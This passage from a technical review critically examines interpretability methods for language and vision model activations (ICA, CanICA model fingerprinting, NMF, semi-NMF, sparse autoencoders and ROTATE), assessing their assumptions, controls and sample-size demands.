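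Critical units with extreme activations would explain both the matching and the masking results. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a few activations that are far larger than the rest and nearly constant across inputs. These act much like fixed bias terms, and the models cannot work without them. Setting such a unit to zero removes a constant that later layers rely on, so performance can collapse even if the unit carries no information about the input. To separate these effects, one could replace each masked unit's activation with its average instead of zero, and compare the functional networks with equally large groups of the highest-variance units.

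Masking made the larger models fail almost completely. After Liu and colleagues masked ten networks in Qwen, its accuracy was zero on five of six classification tests. A model that had lost only the ability to judge sentiment would still get about half of two-way choices right, so zero means that Qwen had stopped giving usable answers. ChatGLM failed similarly. These results are evidence that the masked units are necessary for producing text, but not that each network has its own function.

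In one example, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGLM to summarize a news article. It still wrote a good summary with a random 15% of its units masked. When they masked the ten functional networks one at a time, most outputs were fragmentary, nonsensical or missing. Masking the largest network, with 4,016 of 114,688 units, still left a mostly readable summary, while masking one with 1,795 units left only a few meaningless characters.

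*The LLM Language Network* also found that masking selected units harmed language tasks much more than masking random ones, but it chose those units with a language localizer from neuroscience rather than ICA. So showing that ICA adds something would require comparing its networks with groups of units chosen by simpler methods.

### Keeping only the functional networks

Besides masking the networks, Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the units that belonged to at least one network and masking the rest. They extracted between 10 and 512 components. On AG News, GPT-2 reached an accuracy of 0.685 with 86 units, 0.846 with 830 and 0.861 with 1,606, which equals its unmasked accuracy. They conclude that about 10% of the units are enough for acceptable performance.

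On the acceptability test CoLA, both larger models scored 0.6913 at every setting from 64 to 512 components. A model would get the same score by calling every sentence acceptable, because 721 of the 1,043 validation sentences are acceptable. Qwen also scored 0.6913 without masking, so we can't tell from this test whether the remaining units preserved any knowledge of grammar. The results on topics and question answering are better evidence.

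The experiment didn't include a comparison with the same number of high-variance units, so it doesn't show that ICA selects better units than a simple ranking by variance would. In a January 2026 revision, Liu and colleagues add that amplifying the units in these networks can improve a model's performance overall or on particular tasks. Improvements are harder to attribute to general damage to the model, provided that the researchers chose the networks and the amount of amplification using data separate from the test data.

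### Which axis did the 2025 study make independent?

The study draws on spatial ICA of brain images but takes its functional networks from the mixing matrix A. This suggests that the tokens are the observations.

The paper describes the rows of A as the networks, which complicates this reading. When X = AS has one recorded signal per unit, A has one row per unit and one column per component, so the networks should be the columns. A transposed matrix in the code would explain the discrepancy.

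The overlap between networks is also consistent with a decomposition across tokens. If the weights of different networks were independent over the units, two networks of 37 units would rarely share any. But the overlap is only suggestive, because differences in variance between units can make the same units extreme in several components under either orientation.

ICA therefore most likely made the token courses independent, although we would need to check the code to be sure. In that case, a 60-token news item provides only 60 observations for ten components, fewer than the k² = 100 that efficient algorithms need in theory, even ignoring constant factors. Some of the networks from single texts could then be spurious, and we would learn little from the study about decomposing across units.

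### Fingerprinting models with CanICA

The *FNF* paper of January 2026 comes closer to a decomposition across units. Liu and colleagues use canonical ICA (CanICA), which brain researchers developed to find independent spatial maps in data from several people. The maps over units should therefore be independent, although the paper's equations are inconsistent on this point, as discussed earlier.

The procedure looks for disguised copies of a model by comparing two models as follows:

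1. Run the same ten Wikipedia passages through both models and record the output of one transformer block in each.
2. Extract 64 components from each model and keep the units with the largest weights on each component.
3. Average the activations of those units at every token, which gives 64 activity courses per model for each passage.
4. Compute the rank correlation between every course in one model and every course in the other, and average over the ten passages.
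5. Take the highest of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 average correlations as the score.

The two models can have different widths because the comparison uses activity over tokens instead of matching units by position.

| Models compared | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned versions and their base or sibling models | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Models before and after pruning half their parameters | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| A merged model and its three sources | 0.84 to 0.96 |
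| Models and copies with reordered or rescaled parameters | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B and two versions with added layers | 0.57 and 0.58 |
| Different sizes or generations from one model series | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| Independently trained models | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Liu and colleagues consider correlations above 0.5 strong. This cutoff separates all the directly derived models in the table from the independently trained ones, though one heavily pruned model only just exceeds it. The correlation between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B is below the cutoff. They come from the same series, but neither is necessarily a copy of the other.

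The paper gives no rate of false accusations, and the sample is too small to estimate one well. It includes seven pairs from different families or with independent training. Even if these were a random sample, zero errors in seven pairs would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 35% at the 95% confidence level, which is a serious uncertainty for a tool meant to detect theft.

### What the fingerprint tests establish

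The score barely changed with the number of passages in the only comparison that tested this. For two related versions of ChatGLM, the score was 0.580 with ten passages and 0.578 with 100. The number of components affected the score more.

| Components | ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 (related) | Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B (unrelated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
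| 64 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 128 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The related pair always scores higher, but its score falls below the 0.5 cutoff with 10 or 20 components. An investigator has to choose the number of components in advance, because changing it could reverse the conclusion.

One robustness test used a matrix close in size to the running example. It compared LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B, which both have 4,096 units, on ten sentences from the sentiment dataset SST-2. These sentences contain only about ten tokens each, so ten of them give roughly 100 rows. The models' score was 0.44, compared with 0.87 on Wikipedia passages.

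Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to unreliable correlations in short texts. Chance alone can come close to this score. A rank correlation over ten unrelated values has a standard deviation of about 0.33, which averaging over ten texts reduces to about 0.11. If 4,096 such averages were independent, the highest would typically be around 0.37. So the result for SST-2 is only slightly above chance, and we can't tell whether the components were also worse. With several hundred tokens per text, the same calculation gives a highest average of less than 0.1, so chance does not explain the high scores on Wikipedia.

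It also doesn't explain why unrelated models score up to 0.38 on Wikipedia. They may respond similarly to common properties of the text, such as punctuation, or to a token's position. LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B still scored 0.74 on sequences of random tokens, so the matching activity does not have to depend on the text's meaning.

Permuting the units is an easy robustness test for ICA, because in a decomposition across units it only reorders the observations and leaves their distribution unchanged. Rotating the residual stream would be a much harder test. As described above, a copier could rotate it without changing the model's predictions, and the groups of high-weight units would generally change. Liu and colleagues don't test rotation. It would not affect their baseline, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which depends only on inner products between samples.

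CKA wrongly gave a similarity score of 0.91 to the unrelated models ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B, and a score of almost zero to a model and its pruned version. The new fingerprint handled both cases correctly. However, this comparison doesn't show how much ICA contributed, because CKA compares whole representations while the fingerprint uses the single best-matching pair of activity courses.

A further experiment used the same groups of units in both models. With LLaMA2-7B-chat's groups, the average correlation was between 0.32 and 0.89 for four related models, but almost exactly zero for two independently trained ones. We would expect this if fine-tuning leaves most units in their original roles and independent training puts unrelated units in the same positions. Random groups could well show the same contrast, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the stability of units under fine-tuning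 than for ICA.

Comparing the fingerprint with equally large random groups of units, groups of high-variance units, and principal components would show how much ICA contributes. High-variance units might also work as a fingerprint, because closely related models probably inherit them in the same positions with similar activity.

### Comparing both orientations on one network

Neither paper by Liu and colleagues compares a decomposition across units with one across tokens on the same activations, and ICA Lens uses only one orientation. We can't tell from these results which orientation works better, because the studies also differ in their models, layers, numbers of tokens and tests.

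A direct comparison would take little compute. One could record a language model's hidden MLP neurons and residual stream on the same 100 texts, standardize every unit, and decompose each matrix across units and across samples with the same k. One could then run the same tests on both decompositions, such as whether they predict the topics of new texts and whether masking the groups of units they find does more damage than masking random or high-variance groups.

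One should also repeat both decompositions after rotating the units at random. The sample profiles from a decomposition across samples should not change, apart from differences between restarts, so this checks the code. If the components from a decomposition across units are no more non-Gaussian before the rotation than after it, ICA found no non-Gaussian structure specific to that layer's axes. Based on the rotation tests and the architecture, we expect a larger drop in non-Gaussianity for hidden MLP neurons than for the residual stream. A few extreme units could also cause a drop, so the analyst would need to remove them and check that it remains.

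## Other factorizations and the axis each one constrains

ICA makes one factor independent and lets the other restore the product. Other methods constrain the sample profiles, the unit weights or both in different ways. If S holds k sample profiles and T holds k sets of unit weights, most of these methods look for

X ≈ STᵀ

As with ICA, many choices of S and T fit X equally well, and the constraint has to choose among them.

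### Non-negative matrix factorization

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of S and T to be zero or positive, so components can add to each other but never cancel. It suits layers whose activations are never negative, such as those after a ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero), but not the residual stream, where activations can be negative. The average activation pattern stays in the data because subtracting means would create negative values.

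Non-negativity on both factors may still leave several answers. Here is a version of the earlier four pictures in which no unit goes below zero:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal outdoors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Animal indoors | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Landscape | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Empty room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One exact factorization has an "animal" component with profile (1, 1, 0, 0) and weights (2, 2, 1, 1), and an "outdoors" component with profile (1, 0, 1, 0) and weights (1, 1, 2, 2). Another gives each pair of units its own component, with profiles (3, 2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 2, 0). The first corresponds to ICA's solution across samples and the second to its solution across units, and NMF also allows a range of solutions between them. A new picture that activated only units 1 and 2 would rule out the first factorization, and a new unit that responded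 only to animals would rule out the second.

In noise-free data, the NMF solution is unique if each component has at least one sample in which it alone is active and at least one unit in which it alone has weight. A wide matrix makes the first condition much harder to meet. Suppose there are ten components, each active on a random fifth of the samples and with weight on a random fifth of the units. In the running example, each component would have on average about 110 units to itself but fewer than three samples, and the chance that at least one component has no sample to itself is about 50%. If k rises to n, NMF can also fit the data exactly by using one component per sample, which is useless.

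### NMF on visual cortex and image networks

Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, used a Bayesian version of NMF on fMRI responses to natural images. Their model is

D = RW + E

where D has one row per image and one column per voxel, R holds the components' responses to the images, W holds their voxel weights, and E is Gaussian noise. Every entry of R and W has an exponential prior, which rules out negative values and makes small ones more likely than large ones. The constraint therefore falls on both axes.

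The priors would not favour either of the two factorizations of the four pictures. If all entries of a factor share one prior rate, both factorizations have the same prior density once we scale each component to maximize it. A mixture that takes one component's weights from each factorization has a higher prior density than either. The data must still include samples or units that distinguish the solutions.

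Marvi and colleagues analysed data from four people who had each seen 10,000 images, and extracted 20 components from each of three visual pathways. They ran the algorithm 50 times, discarded components that did not recur, clustered the rest and took the median of each cluster. As with ICASSO, checking for recurrence across runs mainly tests the optimizer. They then applied a stronger test, keeping the components that were most consistent between people on 1,000 shared images.

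To check their interpretations, they correlated each component's responses with people's ratings of what the images showed. In the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, they found components for faces (0.80), bodies (0.70), scenes (0.63), food (0.60) and text (0.44). The lateral pathway had five components, including implied motion (0.66), hand actions (0.45) and scenes (0.30). The dorsal pathway had two, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.39. The ratings therefore support the labels for faces and bodies much better than some of the others.

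NMF depends on the unit basis. When Marvi and colleagues rotated simulated data, decomposed them and undid the rotation, PCA recovered the original components but NMF did not. NMF must fail to some extent here, because a rotation generally produces negative values that the product of two non-negative factors can't reproduce. We therefore can't use the earlier rotation control on NMF, because a poor result after rotation could reflect the negative values whether or not the original axes were special.

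They used this dependence to compare brains with networks. For each run, they recorded which pairs of images had the same strongest component. They then averaged these records over the 50 runs and correlated the brain's resulting matrix with the network's. For a trained AlexNet, the table compares this score with two standard measures that ignore rotations.

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
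| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear prediction of voxels | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Similarity of image-by-image distances | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Shared strongest components | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Marvi and colleagues conclude that image networks share their axes of tuning mainly with the ventral pathway. The evidence is less clear when they match components one to one, because similarity is then only modest in all three pathways. The study used 10,000 images per person, so it can't show how NMF would perform on 100 images.

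Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, offer one explanation for why non-negative activations might make single units meaningful. They consider a classifier whose inputs depend on sparse, non-negative hidden variables. If the layer has exactly as many units as there are variables, its activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations, then the best solution gives each unit exactly one variable. In their simulations, networks without the non-negativity constraint recovered the variables only as mixtures. The proof needs further idealized assumptions, and real layers may have to represent far more variables than they have units.

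### Semi-non-negative factorization

Semi-non-negative factorization drops the constraint on the unit weights:

X ≈ STᵀ, with S ≥ 0

A factorization that requires only the sample profiles S to be non-negative can handle activations of both signs, but the constraint is weak. Any non-negative blend of valid sample profiles is also valid, because the unit weights T can change to restore the product. The method also does not depend on the unit basis. If we rotate the units, T rotates with them and S stays the same, as in a decomposition across samples.

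Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, add a second constraint that does depend on the basis. They decompose the hidden MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, and alternate between these steps:

1. Hold S fixed and solve for T by least squares.
2. In each component, keep the 1% of neurons with the largest weights (5% in GPT-2) and set the rest to zero.
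3. Hold T fixed and update S by multiplying its entries by non-negative factors, so that none can change sign.

Llama has 14,336 hidden neurons per layer, and each component keeps about 143 of them, or 1%. If the neurons were arbitrary axes with Gaussian weights, the largest 1% would hold only about 8% of a component's squared weight. Yet keeping 1% gave better steering scores than keeping 5% or 10% in every Llama layer tested. This suggests that the neurons' axes matter, although repeating the analysis after a rotation would test this more directly.

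This study comes closer to a wide matrix than most. It used only 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, with one row per token. At 20 tokens per sentence, that would be about 4,000 rows, or three to four neurons per row in Llama. The effective sample size is smaller because the tokens come from related sentences. Shafran and colleagues still extracted 100 to 400 components.

They labelled each component from the tokens on which it was strongest. They then had a language model write new sentences, some that fit the label and some that did not, and compared the component's similarity to the two sets. In most layers, more than three quarters of the components were more similar to the fitting sentences. A component with an arbitrary label should pass this test about half the time, so the result is good but not overwhelming evidence for the labels. The scores were comparable to those of public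 sparse autoencoders.

The steering test amplified one component while the model continued the phrase "I think that". Another language model rated the text's fluency and how well it expressed the component's concept, each from 0 to 2. Semi-NMF beat the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on sentences without a concept from the average on sentences with it. This is impressive because semi-NMF is unsupervised, while difference-in-means had 144 labelled sentences for each concept.

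The absolute scores were low, however. In Llama, the average combined score for semi-NMF ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2, even though the test used the best of several strengths and both signs for each component. Shafran and colleagues also left out PCA and ICA because earlier work had found them weaker than sparse autoencoders. *ICA Lens* questions one of the comparisons they cite, so we don't know whether semi-NMF would beat a well-fitted ICA.

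Their analysis of weekdays shows how components can share neurons. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons common to all seven weekday components raised every weekday's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others.

The seven weekday components share a core set of neurons, so their weights over the neurons are not independent. ICA across units would probably separate this core from the neurons specific to each day, giving a general "weekday" component that semi-NMF spreads over the seven. Both descriptions could be useful, and the intervention results support both the core and the individual days.

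### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes each sample with a code c of m numbers, most of them zero:

c = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Wc + b

E and e form the encoder, which computes the code from the activations x. W and b form the decoder, which reconstructs the activations from the code. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the code's entries, or limits how many entries can be nonzero. Over all samples, the factorization is

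X ≈ CWᵀ

after we subtract b from every row. The constraint applies to the rows of C, so samples are the observations. A rotation of the units does not change the best achievable loss, since E and W can rotate with the data.

Zhou and Klindt describe when a sparse autoencoder could recover more features than there are units. Suppose two units represent three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is active at a time, the two units are enough to identify it. If two can be active together, the first two add up to (0.5, 0.87), which the third would also produce with its sign reversed. More generally, features are recoverable in principle if at most q are active at once and no combination of 2q or fewer of their directions cancels out.

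Zhou and Klindt also tested an algorithm that had to learn the directions instead of being given them. Its components had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true features when only one feature was active at a time, and the correlation fell noticeably as more became active.

With few samples, a sparse autoencoder can memorize them. For 100 samples in general position and 4,096 units, there is always an encoder that activates a different entry of the code for each sample, and the decoder can then store the sample as that entry's direction. The reconstruction is perfect and each code has a single nonzero entry. If the decoder's directions have length one, no other exact reconstruction has a smaller sparsity penalty. The training objective would therefore not favor meaningful features over memorized samples.

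An autoencoder can learn a feature that applies beyond one sample only if the feature occurs many times in the training data. Suppose the autoencoder has 16,384 features and 50 are active on each token. With 100 tokens, the average feature would be active 0.3 times. An average of 100 activations per feature would require about 33,000 tokens. But features differ widely in frequency, and one that occurs on one token in a million needs 100 million tokens to appear 100 times.

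Shafran and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders with only 100 features on their 200 sentences. Weak penalties made features active on too many tokens, while strong penalties left many features never active. Training was less stable and more sensitive to the settings, and they had to train 252 autoencoders to find usable ones. The selected autoencoders still did worse than semi-NMF on the same data. The study does not separate the effect of having little data from that of having few features, or measure whether the same features recur in new samples.

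Features may be unstable even with ample data. Shafran and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. If retraining on identical data gives different features, then training on a new sample of 100 inputs probably would too.

Researchers with 100 samples can avoid most of this by using a public autoencoder trained on the same model and layer, so they only have to compute the codes for their own samples. This works only for networks that have a public autoencoder, such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and the features may fit unusual inputs poorly.

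### ROTATE: searching over the vocabulary

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, which decomposes the weights of one MLP neuron at a time and uses no activations. Each neuron has weight vectors that read from the residual stream and one that writes to it. Multiplying any of these by the model's unembedding matrix U gives one logit for every token in the vocabulary. For the writing vector, the logits show which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses.

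ROTATE looks for directions close to the neuron's weights w whose logits have high kurtosis, so that a few tokens stand out from the rest:

1. Draw a random vector h and form the reflection R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖².
2. Compute the reflected weights v = wR and their logits z = vU.
3. Change h by gradient descent to minimize −λ log(1 + kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w), where λ sets the balance between kurtosis and closeness to w.
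4. Save v as a "vocabulary channel", and mask the tokens with the most extreme logits.
5. Repeat without the masked tokens until there are 50 channels.

The vocabulary tokens are the observations here. For w, the factorization is a sum of channels,

w ≈ Σ αᵢvᵢ

and the constraint is on each channel's logits. The channels need not be at right angles to each other. The reflection itself doesn't constrain the search, because some reflection takes w to any other vector of the same length. This explains why Avrahamy and colleagues saw no benefit from combining two reflections to make a true rotation. Only the cosine term keeps a channel close to its neuron.

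ROTATE avoids the question of whether the residual stream has a privileged basis. If we rotate the residual stream, w and U rotate together, so the logits stay the same. The vocabulary axes are meaningful because each one is a token. But ROTATE assumes that single MLP neurons are sensible objects to decompose.

Although the vocabulary is large, ROTATE also searches a large space, so high kurtosis is easy to find even in a random unembedding matrix. Gemma 2 2B has 256,000 tokens and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. If its unembedding matrix were random, our earlier estimate for noise spikes would give an excess kurtosis of about 21 for a direction that points at a single token. Avrahamy and colleagues had a version of this problem with "glitch tokens", which are rarely trained tokens with extreme vectors. The search kept returning to these tokens, so they had to mask them from the start.

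The neurons' own weights give better evidence of real structure, because nobody selected them for high kurtosis. In the language model OLMo-2 7B, the median kurtosis of these logits was near zero at the start of training and rose sharply early on. In two other models, among neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept, the median neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% or 95% of random neurons from the same layers.

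### How well the channels describe neurons

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The search used no text, but they used two million tokens to describe and test the channels. A channel was "faithful" if sentences written to fit its description activated the neuron significantly more than neutral sentences did. To test "completeness", they had a language model choose which of five descriptions best explained why the neuron responded to a text.

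| Test | ROTATE | Sparse autoencoder features | Chance baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.33 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.49 to 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.49 | 0.20 |

ROTATE scored higher in every layer. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the sparse autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to explain single neurons. It also used only the 15 autoencoder features most similar to each neuron's weights, while ROTATE had 50 channels available per neuron.

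Removing a channel from the neuron's reading weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts assigned to that channel and left it almost unchanged on others. Part of this difference results from the assignment method, because each text was assigned to the channel that aligned best with its activations. The test on writing weights avoids this problem. Removing a channel from those weights made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in text decoded from the neuron, while removing another channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent.

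With four random starts on 50 neurons, matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. This again tests only the optimizer, because the weights and the vocabulary stay the same. One could also split the vocabulary into random halves, as we split the units earlier, and check whether both halves give the same channels.

Avrahamy and colleagues report that FastICA performed at or below chance as an alternative way to decompose the weights. We can't infer from this how ICA performs on activations. ROTATE also can't replace a decomposition of X, because it doesn't show which components are active on the 100 inputs. We could find out by projecting the inputs onto the channels, but we would miss features that the model doesn't express through its vocabulary, such as a token's position.

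### The methods side by side

In the table, the demand for samples refers to finding the components. Checking that they apply to new inputs always takes more samples.

| Method | Constrained factor | Observation axis | Depends on the unit basis? | Demand for samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICA across samples | sample profiles (independent) | samples | no | high, at least of order k² |
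| ICA across units | unit weights (independent) | units | yes | moderate, to estimate the weights |
| NMF | both (non-negative) | both | yes | moderate, with inputs that isolate components |
| Semi-NMF | sample profiles (non-negative) | samples | only if it also limits the number of units | moderate; one study used 200 sentences |
| Sparse autoencoder | sample codes (sparse) | samples | no | very high to train, low if a public one exists |
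| ROTATE | logits of each channel (heavy-tailed) | vocabulary tokens | on MLP neurons, but not on residual-stream axes | none |
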